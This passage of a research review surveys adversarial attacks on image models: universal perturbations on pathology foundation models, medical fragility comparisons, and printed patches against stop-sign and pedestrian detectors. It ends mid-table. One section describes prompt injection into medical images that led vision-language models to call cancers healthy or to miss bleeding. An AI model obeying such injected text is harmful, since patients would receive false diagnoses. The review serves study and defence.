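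Perturbations computed for one image at a time succeeded every time, even when each pixel could change by only the smallest amount that would alter its stored value. They also succeeded consistently when the attack could change only 20% of the pixels. Those pixels could be anywhere in the image, rather than grouped together as in a patch.

Foote and colleagues then tested whether the noise would mislead a person. They took 20 tumour images that had fooled the model and asked a pathologist, who did not know the correct labels, to classify the original and altered versions twice each. The pathologist scored 17 and 18 out of 20 on the originals and 18 both times on the altered versions, so the noise had no apparent effect on the diagnosis.

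This was a small test with one pathologist, and it used noise computed for individual images, not the universal pattern. It measured whether the diagnosis changed, not whether the pathologist could tell that someone had altered the image.

The most extensive test of transfer in medical imaging concerns pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on tissue images, often from millions of slides. A foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and developers train small classifiers on those features for particular tasks. Many diagnostic tools can therefore share one foundation model and any weakness it has.

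Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked the features directly. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, they looked for a noise pattern δ that solves

minimise over δ: average of cos( f(x), f(x + δ) ), with every value in δ between −ε and ε

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Minimising it makes the features of the altered image as unlike those of the original as possible. The attack does not aim for any particular wrong diagnosis. The researchers randomly masked parts of the pattern and ignored some of the network's internal connections while computing gradients, to stop the pattern from relying on details of one network.

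They computed the pattern on a model called UNI2-h from 900 images, which took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They then tested it on seven foundation models, including UNI2-h, each with its own classifier for nine types of tissue. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common types. The attacker had no access to the other six models, but accuracy still fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath.

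Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy came from the pattern's structure. Patterns computed for individual images reduced accuracy to zero on those images but left it at 95% on new ones, so they could not replace a universal pattern.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than Finlayson and colleagues' black-box test, because the targets were different models with different training. But they were not entirely independent, since only four developers produced the seven models and all seven are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small blocks. The pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with those blocks.

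The published version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), answers part of this objection. The researchers applied the same pattern to two convolutional networks, an older design that does not divide an image into blocks in this way. On one outside dataset, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.9% for KimiaNet and from 83.1% to 20.0% for CSCO.

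Wang and colleagues describe the noise as visually imperceptible, but they set its limit, ε, at 20 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, about four times the limit Finlayson and colleagues used. They acknowledge "clear visual perturbations" in one of the additional datasets. They did not test whether pathologists could see the pattern.

The effect on whole slides was smaller. Pathology software usually cuts a slide into many small tiles, analyses each one and combines the results. Wang and colleagues added noise to every tile before it reached SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides. They computed the noise using SlideChat's own image-reading component, so the attack was not fully black-box. Accuracy across all tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, though it fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on one clinically important task, predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. An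 attacker would also have to alter the tiles after the software had cut them, or know where the cuts would fall.

An attacker may not need medical images to compute a universal pattern. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that patterns computed from everyday photographs also fooled classifiers for skin lesions, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography, a type of retinal scan. The paper's explanation is that many medical models start from networks trained on such photographs. Keeping patient data private may therefore give less protection than it seems, although the paper tested noise, not patches.

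### Written instructions in the image

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, can be attacked by a simpler method. These models can read text in images, so an attacker can write an instruction in the image. This is a form of prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into the material that a model processes. Like a patch, the writing is visible and confined to part of the image, but the attacker does not optimise it and needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

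Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. One instruction was to name the organ, "but state it looks healthy". The share of answers that missed the cancer rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

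Those rates combine tests that put the instruction in the typed request, in the medical image, or in another image shown just before it. The last method generally did less harm. Tiny or faint lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models.

The attack raised the miss rate on every type of image, by an average of 32 percentage points on ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 on MRI, 58 on CT and 61 on tissue slides. With three patients per type, most of the differences between these figures could be due to chance. The study included no healthy patients, so it could not test whether text would make a model report a cancer that was not there.

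The models named the correct organ in only 59% to 80% of cases, and even without an attack they missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers, so a hospital would have had little reason to rely on them for diagnosis.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video. They tested four models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy, with tasks such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps and spotting surgical sponges. Misleading text shown throughout the clip reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. Text shown only at the start or the end of the clip reduced accuracy less, to 71% and 73% respectively for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

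A smaller test showed that text can cause both false alarms and missed bleeding. Text that falsely reported bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Text reporting no bleeding made all four models miss real bleeding in some clips. GPT-o4-mini-high did just as badly when the text looked like routine information from the endoscopy device, which staff might well overlook. The other three models were less affected by this version than by the plain text. Each result is based on ten clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

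When the researchers asked the models to reason in steps, the false text also led the models to misjudge the flow and amount of blood before they reached the wrong conclusion. This suggests that the text changed how the models described the scene, not just their final answer.

Both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so their error rates should not be taken as estimates for current systems. The studies do show that an attacker can mislead such models without computing anything, which supports the critics' argument that attackers would usually prefer a simpler method to an adversarial patch.

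No published study appears to have tested an optimised, visible patch on a medical vision-language model. The nearest equivalent is MedFocusLeak, an attack described in *When Background Matters* (2026). Like a patch in the corner of a scan, it changes only background areas that have no diagnostic value, but the changes are too faint to see. It draws the model's attention towards the altered background, so that the model gives a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack suggests that a model can fail without any change to the part of the image that a doctor would examine, but it does not show what a printed or pasted patch would do.

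### Scans and tasks without patch tests

There also appear to be no published tests of optimised, visible patches on medical segmentation models, or on any models that process CT, MRI or endoscopic images. Researchers have attacked several of these systems, but with other methods.

Most attacks designed specifically for medical images target segmentation, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) introduced a perturbation that makes a model draw an outline chosen by the attacker, and demonstrated it on images of skin lesions and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

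*Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) used the fast gradient sign method on MRI models. This basic white-box attack changes every pixel slightly in a single step. *PolypDB* (2024) applied the same method to models that outline polyps in colonoscopy images. The 2023 survey also mentions an attack on the software that turns an MRI scanner's raw signals into a picture.

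These experiments show that the models are sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, but the results are a poor guide to the effect of a patch. A patch might distort an organ's outline only where it covers the organ, or it might distort the outline some distance away, and nobody seems to have measured which happens. A CT or MRI scan is usually a stack of many slices. If a model combines information from neighbouring slices, a patch on one slice might have little effect, and the attacker might have to alter many slices consistently.

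Khanal and colleagues come closest to filling the gap for MRI, but they tested their optimised adversarial patches only on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. Their medical images contained natural artefacts instead. A standard vision transformer classified a pacemaker on a chest X-ray as a lung mass in 74% of trials. Another classified a dark spot on a brain MRI, caused by a distortion of the magnetic field, as small bleeds in 85% of trials. Each figure comes from a single image, but the examples show that ordinary marks can cause serious errors.

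## Whether medical models are more fragile than models of everyday images

Medical papers often say that diagnostic models are easier to fool than models of everyday photographs. The main source for this claim is *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019), whose comparison greatly overstates the gap. In a better-matched experiment, radiology models were still more fragile, but some pathology results suggest the opposite. All of these studies used faint noise spread over the whole image, not patches.

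### The original comparison

Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues: diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. They also trained chest X-ray models with three and four labels. Every model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They ran four white-box attacks and varied ε, the most that any pixel value may change, from 0.2/255 to 5/255.

At an ε of 1/255, normally a single brightness level, the strongest attacks made the models fail almost completely. One of these, projected gradient descent, improves a perturbation over many small steps. It reduced accuracy from 91.0% to zero on retinal images, from 94.0% to zero on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin photographs. The single-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 1.2%, 1.9% and 30.0%, respectively.

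Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday images. They said attacks on everyday images often need an ε above 8/255, but they took that figure from an earlier paper by Kurakin and colleagues, where it applies to targeted attacks. Their own attacks were untargeted. With 1,000 labels, a targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one because it must produce one chosen label rather than any wrong one.

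Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) provide a fairer figure for everyday images in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They also ran untargeted projected gradient descent with 20 steps on a ResNet-50, but their model was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The table shows its accuracy after the attack.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Labels | Unaltered images | ε = 0.3/255 | ε = 1/255 |
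|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Benz and colleagues) | 1,000 | 93.0% | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Chest X-rays (Ma and colleagues) | 2 | 94.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays (Ma and colleagues) | 3 | 90.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays (Ma and colleagues) | 4 | 84.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At ε = 1/255, the everyday-image model did about as badly as the medical ones, so the supposed eightfold gap disappears. At ε = 0.3/255, the X-ray models were clearly worse. The difference may be larger than the table shows, because Ma and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, while Benz and colleagues used 0 to 1. If ε applied to the rescaled values, the X-ray models failed under changes half as large as the table lists.

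Later reviews have repeated the claim, including the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* supports it with accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI, measured at an ε of 0.004 (about 1/255). These are all higher than the everyday-image model's 0.5% at about the same ε, so on their own they are not evidence that medical models are more fragile.

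### Why raw accuracies are hard to compare

The number of labels can change the result even when everything else stays the same. Suppose a model sorts photographs into 1,000 labels, half of them animals and half objects. On 100 unaltered photographs, it gives the exact label 80 times and a label from the correct half 98 times. After an untargeted attack, it gives the exact label only 5 times, but 70 of the 95 errors are near misses, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

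On the same photographs with the same perturbations, the model's accuracy under attack is 5% when scored on 1,000 labels and 75% when scored on just two, animal and object.

Correcting for lucky guesses does not solve the problem. Random guessing would score 0.1% on the first task and 50% on the second. The share of its above-chance performance that the model keeps is

(5 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1) ≈ 6% with 1,000 labels, and (75 − 50) / (98 − 50) ≈ 52% with two.

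An attack aimed only at the two-class decision would try to push images across the boundary between animals and objects. It would do more damage than this one, but would usually need a larger perturbation.

Extra labels therefore tend to make untargeted attacks easier. The X-ray models fit this pattern, as the fast gradient sign method at 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two labels, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. This makes the two-label X-ray model's result more striking, because it had only one possible wrong answer but still did worse at 0.3/255 than a model with 999 possible wrong answers.

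A model's accuracy before the attack also affects the measured success rate. The ResNet-50 that Benz and colleagues tested correctly classified 93.0% of their test photographs but only 76.1% of ImageNet's standard test images. Because their success rates include images that the model already got wrong, an attack that did nothing would score 7% on their photographs and 24% on ImageNet's.

Image resolution also differs. Ma and colleagues' medical images had 150,528 values each, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a colour image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel everyday images that they also mention. In an early explanation of adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network behaves roughly linearly, so many tiny changes to its input can add up to a large change in its output. More pixels let the attacker make more of these changes, although a network trained on larger images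 may give each pixel less weight.

Finally, noise with the same ε is easier to see on some kinds of images than on others. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered images with the originals and found the noise most noticeable on chest X-rays, so noise that is invisible on a retinal photograph may be visible on an X-ray at the same ε.

### A better-matched comparison

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, removed several of these differences. They trained the same six convolutional networks on each of seven radiology datasets, covering X-ray, CT and MRI, and four datasets of everyday images. Every task had two classes, every image measured 224×224 pixels, and the training sets in both groups ranged from 500 to 1,750 images. The radiology models were substantially more vulnerable to adversarial attack.

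The researchers link this to a property of the datasets that they call label sharpness, which they estimate as

K = max over pairs of images of |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

The labels yⱼ and yₖ are each 0 or 1, and ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ is the distance between the two images, calculated from the differences between their pixels. A pair with the same label gives zero, so K is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. K was typically about 2.5 times as high in the radiology datasets, which means their closest images with different labels were about 2.5 times closer together.

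It makes intuitive sense that medical models would be more fragile than models of everyday images, because a model that has to react to small differences is also likely to react to small perturbations. A small tumour changes the correct label of a breast MRI from healthy to cancer but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas a photograph of a cat differs from one of a lorry almost everywhere.

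The match was not perfect, however. Three of the four everyday datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST) consist of tiny images that the researchers had to enlarge. They also chose the everyday classes at random, which usually gives a pair that is easy to tell apart. The radiology models tended to perform worse even on unaltered images.

How easily an attack fools a model can depend heavily on the classes. When Benz and colleagues attacked a model trained on ImageNet, it got every image of one orchid species right and every image in the class "screen" wrong. A model that distinguishes very similar everyday classes, such as two closely related birds, might therefore be as fragile as a medical one. If so, medical models would be fragile because doctors need fine distinctions, not because of anything peculiar to medical images.

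### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues proposed two other explanations. The first was that medical images contain complex biological textures. Their saliency maps, which show where pixel changes would most affect the model's output, had much larger sensitive areas for some medical images than for everyday photographs. Texture may make the model sensitive to areas that have little to do with the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more areas to exploit. The researchers considered this only a partial explanation, since everyday images can have complex textures too.

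Their second and preferred explanation was that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for simple medical tasks. The argument depends on the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. They changed an image by increasing amounts in two directions, one computed from the model under attack and the other from separately trained models. They then plotted the loss for each combination of changes as the height of a surface. This loss surface was fairly flat around the everyday photographs but rose very steeply around the medical images. On a steep surface, which researchers call sharp, a tiny change to the image can make the answer much worse.

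A sharp loss surface is largely another description of fragility, and it does not show that the network's size caused that fragility. Ma and colleagues used only ResNet-50, so they could not test the effect of size.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, using five networks on three kinds of medical image. They trained each network ten times from random starting weights. All five averaged between 95% and 97.5% accuracy on unaltered images, but their accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks differed widely.

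| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1/255 | Skin photograph, ε = 0.1/255 | Retinal scan, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The five-layer network was by far the most robust, which shows that a medical classifier does not have to be as fragile as the ResNet-50 that most studies attack. Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who cannot build a proper defence to choose the simplest model that performs well enough.

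The evidence that size itself is the cause is weaker. Among the ResNets, only the smallest stood out on skin and retinal images, and going from 20 to 50 layers made no consistent difference. The five-layer network differs in design, and its wide filters give it about 8.5 million weights, roughly a third as many as a standard ResNet-50. Depth or filter design may therefore matter more than the number of weights. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the ε values in the table because those values gave the largest gaps between networks. After adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, ResNet-50 did best on retinal scans.

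The experiment included no everyday images, so it cannot show whether oversized networks are a particular problem in medicine. It does show how much chance can affect such comparisons. The accuracy of ResNet-50 on attacked skin photographs had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across the ten training runs. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for a real effect.

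### Differences among medical models

Results from pathology make it even harder to generalise about medical images. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. Projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255, succeeded on 50% of the image tiles. Benz and colleagues fooled their ImageNet model 86% of the time with a slightly smaller ε. By these figures, the medical model is less fragile, although it also had far fewer labels to confuse.

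The same attack at the same ε reduced the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.429 for kidney cancer, but from 0.782 to 0.000 for a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer. Both tasks used stained tissue and the same network design. The stomach cancer model performed worse before the attack, which may partly explain the difference.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested a vision transformer. It matched the ResNet on unaltered kidney cancer images and kept an AUROC of 0.827 under the attack that reduced the ResNet to 0.429. They describe transformers as "orders of magnitude" more robust, but this attack succeeded three to seven times less often against the transformer, depending on ε. A larger convolutional network, pretrained on more data, failed about as often as the ResNet, so size and extra pretraining do not explain the transformer's advantage. At ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded on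 61% to 64% of tiles for all three models.

The transformer's advantage also appears on everyday photographs. At a perturbation size of 0.3/255, Benz and colleagues fooled a comparable transformer on 64% of images, against 86% for ResNet-50. At 1/255, both rates were above 97%.

Even models for the same kind of scan can differ widely in how fragile they are. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies. Each had used only one chest X-ray dataset, and nine had tested only one network design. Their own experiment covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so for an X-ray with *k* diseases, they measured how many of the model's *k* most probable diseases were correct.

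With *k* = 1 and an ε of 1/255, a model trained on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 13.8% on images from that dataset, while one trained on the CheXpert dataset scored 1.6%. The NIH model scored 34.4% on CheXpert images. With *k* = 3, a model trained on the third dataset, PadChest, overtook the NIH model on NIH images, scoring 34.9% against 21.4%. The DenseNet-121 network design did better than ResNet-50 on NIH images but worse on PadChest images.

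The type of error the attacker wanted also mattered. Ghamizi and colleagues tried to push the models towards diseases that rarely occur with the one first predicted, since such mistakes could be especially dangerous. The NIH model's score then fell from 13.8% to about 3%.

These scores probably overstate how robust the models are. In one test, raising the perturbation limit ε increased the score for *k* = 1 from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case score cannot rise, and the attack must have missed stronger perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that the attack ran for too few steps. The measure with *k* = 3 is also awkward for an X-ray with only one disease, which has no second or third true label to match.

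The experiment is a good reason not to quote a single robustness figure for chest X-ray models, or to judge all of medical imaging by one dataset. Ghamizi and colleagues compared these models only with one another, so the experiment does not show that they are as robust as models of everyday images.

### Attackers without access to the model

Most of the figures so far come from white-box attacks. Bortsova and colleagues replied to Ma and colleagues that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without white-box access. In their black-box tests, the noise became visible before it was highly effective. They chose an ε of about 2.6 brightness steps as the best compromise between visibility and effectiveness, and used it to measure how much an attacker gains from a substitute model similar to the target.

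Pretraining made the attack much more effective. When the target and the substitute had the same architecture and both started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the AUROC on retinal images from 0.94 to 0.00. When both started from random weights, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. On chest X-rays, the AUROC fell to 0.31 with pretraining and 0.48 without. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, so they separate healthy from diseased images in similar ways.

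The pattern was reversed for lymph node images, where pretrained models had an AUROC of 0.61 under attack and models without pretraining had 0.41. Pretraining had not improved clean performance on these images, which suggests that the networks retained less of what they learned from ImageNet.

Attacks did less damage when the attacker's substitute model differed from the target in training data and architecture. With random starting weights, a retinal model's AUROC fell from 0.86 on clean images to 0.44 when the substitute had the same training images and architecture. It fell to 0.56 when the substitute was trained on different images, and to 0.75 when the substitute also had only half as many training images. When the architecture differed as well, it fell only to 0.80.

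How fragile a medical model appears therefore depends heavily on how closely an attacker can copy it. Developers also use standard pretrained networks to build models of everyday images, and Bortsova and colleagues did not test whether these networks help attackers more in medicine.

### Noise that is easy to detect

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images were easy for software to detect. They trained simple detectors on the features that a diagnostic model computes shortly before giving its answer. One detector distinguished altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of at least 0.986 across all four attacks and all three types of image. Another, which measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images from the same class, scored at least 0.992. In earlier studies of everyday images, detectors often scored below 0.8 against some of the same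 attacks.

Their explanation is that a medical image normally activates only a small part of the network's feature map. The noise disturbs wide areas outside the diseased region, so its effect stands out. Detectors trained on one attack also recognised the other three.

However, these attacks were not designed to avoid detection. Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat detection methods they know about, and Ma and colleagues expected that noise designed around the diseased area would be harder to detect. Some of Ma and colleagues' detectors were also less reliable, including one that scored only 0.65 against the fast gradient sign method on skin photographs.

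### What this means for patches

The findings on faint noise may not apply to patches. Label sharpness and steep loss surfaces describe how a model responds to very small changes, but a patch can completely change the pixels it covers. A model that resists faint noise well could still fail against a patch.

*AMGAA*, a paper about attacks on transformers, describes an earlier attack called Patch-Fool, which alters selected blocks of the grid into which a transformer divides an image. Transformers may be more vulnerable to this kind of attack than convolutional networks, the reverse of the ranking in pathology.

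The patch experiments described earlier allow only a rough comparison between medical and everyday images. Finlayson and colleagues' patches were about as large as those Brown and colleagues needed, which is no evidence that medical models are more fragile. But Brown and colleagues had to make the model choose a particular label out of 1,000, while Finlayson and colleagues had to do so with only two labels. Finlayson and colleagues also reported no results for smaller patches, which might also have worked.

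A fair test would use the same network for medical and everyday tasks, with the same number of labels and similar accuracy on unpatched images. It would compare results over a range of patch sizes and include a plain grey patch as a control, because a patch covering 1% of an X-ray could hide a small lung nodule, while a patch of the same relative size on a photograph of a dog would leave most of the dog in view.

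## What tests of physical object detection have found

The medical experiments described so far all edited image files. Evidence about printed patches seen by a real camera comes mainly from research on road signs and pedestrians. A printed pattern could hide a stop sign or a person from an object detector, sometimes very reliably. But patches worked much less often when they were small in the picture, when the light changed, or when the researchers had computed the pattern on a different model from the one they attacked. In the largest test on cars sold to the public, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed.

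### What a printed patch has to survive

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and it alters some of those it can. Researchers therefore penalise unprintable colours while they compute the pattern. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used a non-printability score:

L_nps = sum over patch pixels p of ( min over printable colours c of |p − c| )

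For each pixel, the score takes the distance to the nearest printable colour. A pattern made only of printable colours scores zero.

A camera captures less detail of a patch that is farther away. For example, if a camera with a 60-degree field of view records frames 1,920 pixels wide, a patch 25 cm wide spans about 83 pixels at 5 metres and 21 at 20 metres. If the detector shrinks each frame to 608 pixels wide before analysing it, the patch spans only about 26 and 7 pixels.

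*Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues) simulated a camera approaching a patch from 20 metres to 2 metres. The simulated attacker had full access to the target, an ImageNet classifier. A single fixed patch produced the attacker's chosen label 40% of the time, averaged over the approach and 15 target labels. The average ranged from 11% for "alp" to 61% for "gas mask", and success generally rose as the camera came closer. Switching between 12 patterns, each computed for a narrow band of distances, raised the overall average to 51%. A printed patch cannot switch patterns, so it is less effective because its one pattern has to work at every distance.

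A flat patch viewed from 60 degrees off head-on looks half as wide as it does head-on, which compresses its pattern. Shade and glare change the pattern's brightness and contrast, and camera movement during the exposure blurs fine detail. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour, reduces noise and usually compresses the file, and each step can alter the pattern further.

Thys and colleagues prepared their patch for some real-world variation by randomly rotating it by up to 20 degrees, rescaling it, adding noise, and changing its brightness and contrast during optimisation. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that a similar penalty helped at long range, where their earlier, more pixelated patterns had failed. In Yuan and Zhang's reconstructions of real scenes,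 however, penalties for rough or unprintable patterns had little effect on the range of views from which a patch worked. Simulating changes of viewpoint during optimisation widened that range.

### Why hiding an object differs from changing a label

Several of these experiments targeted YOLO v2, a detector that divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. For each box, it calculates a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. It discards boxes whose confidence multiplied by their highest probability falls below a threshold, then removes boxes that largely duplicate others.

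To push every box that would report a stop sign below the threshold, Eykholt and colleagues adjusted their pattern to minimise

J = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign")

where P is the probability of a stop sign in box b of cell s. They used the maximum because one surviving box is enough to reveal the sign. Suppose three boxes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.25. An attack that cuts the first two scores to 0.1 has achieved nothing, because the detector still reports the third box.

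Movement makes a detector harder to fool because the sign shifts into different grid cells of the image as a car approaches, and the detector applies different weights to it. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the image. They solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random at every step of the optimisation.

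A classifier that receives a neatly cropped picture of a sign presents none of these difficulties. In 2017, researchers disputed whether results on such a classifier apply to cars at all.

### The stop-sign dispute

The dispute began with Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They built two road-sign classifiers, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7%, and used full access to them to compute patterns meant to make the classifiers read a stop sign as a particular speed limit. Some patterns were posters covering the whole sign, and others were black and white stickers meant to look like graffiti or street art.

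The researchers first photographed the signs from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. The poster and the art stickers succeeded against the first classifier from all 15 positions, and stickers spelling out words succeeded from 10. The art stickers sometimes succeeded only narrowly; from one position, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The art stickers succeeded against the second classifier from 12 positions.

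They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and analysed every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all the analysed frames, and the art stickers succeeded in 84.8% of them against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second.

The researchers had cropped every image themselves, so that the sign filled the picture as it had during optimisation. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no car receives such pictures, because it first has to find the sign in a wide scene. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the experiment. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues published no detection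 rates, because they thought the effect too obvious to need statistics.

They argued that accurate cropping and resizing had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, which the patterns were supposed to withstand. A detector's boxes are rarely that accurate, so the pattern's position varies slightly from box to box. The classifiers also worked on images of just 32 by 32 pixels, which may have left the attacker fewer pixels to overcome.

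Loose cropping alone does not explain why the detectors were unaffected. In a further test, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view. The art stickers still produced the chosen label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, and some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A simpler explanation is that nobody had computed the patterns for those detectors. Lu and colleagues had in effect run a difficult transfer test, from small classifiers to full detectors. They acknowledged that such detectors might not be immune and claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on one.

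In a 2018 experiment, Eykholt and colleagues used YOLO v2 to compute new adversarial patterns for signs, then filmed each sign starting 30 feet (about 9 metres) away and continuing until it left the frame. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the patterns transferred to a second detector. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
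|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

When moved outdoors, the attack lost 13 to 22 points on the model used to compute the pattern and 40 to 46 points on the other model. A pattern that barely transfers to another model has little margin when conditions get worse.

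Some of these figures may overstate the attack's success. They count every missed frame, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only when its confidence reached 80%, so a pattern that lowered the confidence to 79% counted as a complete success. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 30 feet in about 0.8 seconds, so the experiment tested only the end of a normal approach.

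The same paper describes an early attempt at the opposite attack, in which stickers make a detector report a stop sign that does not exist. When several copies of the sticker were on a wall or cupboard, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Lu and colleagues were right that attacks that fool a classifier do not automatically fool a detector. But within a year, other work contradicted their stronger suggestion that the structure of detectors might make adversarial patterns very hard to find.

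### Hiding people

People, unlike stop signs, vary in shape, clothing and pose. Thys and colleagues wanted a single patch, about 40 cm square, that would hide anyone holding it in front of their body. They computed it on YOLO v2 using photographs of pedestrians and compared three objectives: lowering the detector's confidence that a box contained any object, lowering the probability that the object was a person, and lowering the product of the two.

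| Patch pasted onto test images | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower object confidence | 26.5% |

The first row is 100% because the researchers took the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer. Covering part of the body, as tested with the noise patch, accounts for about 13 points of the loss, and the best patch added another 61.

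Lowering the "person" probability worked badly because the detector tended to report some other object instead. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLO v2 labelled it as one. Such a detection would probably still draw attention in a security system.

These figures come from patches pasted into images. Thys and colleagues also showed a printed patch generally working in a video, but they gave no success rate for it. Most failures in the pasted tests happened when the patch was off-centre, and the position of the printed patch also seemed important. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, so Thys and colleagues suggested computing future patches on several detectors at once.

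### From pasted patches to photographs

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, had 20 volunteers photograph printed patches in public places with their phones, to cover a wider range of locations than a few minutes of video can. The collection has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each 10 inches (25 cm) across. The researchers had used three detectors to compute patches meant to cause false detections of ten kinds of object, such as a cat, a suitcase or a person.

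For comparison, they also pasted the patches into ordinary photographs. The table gives the share of patches that made the detector report the intended object when tested on the same detector used to compute them. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the image.

| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small only | Photographed, small only |
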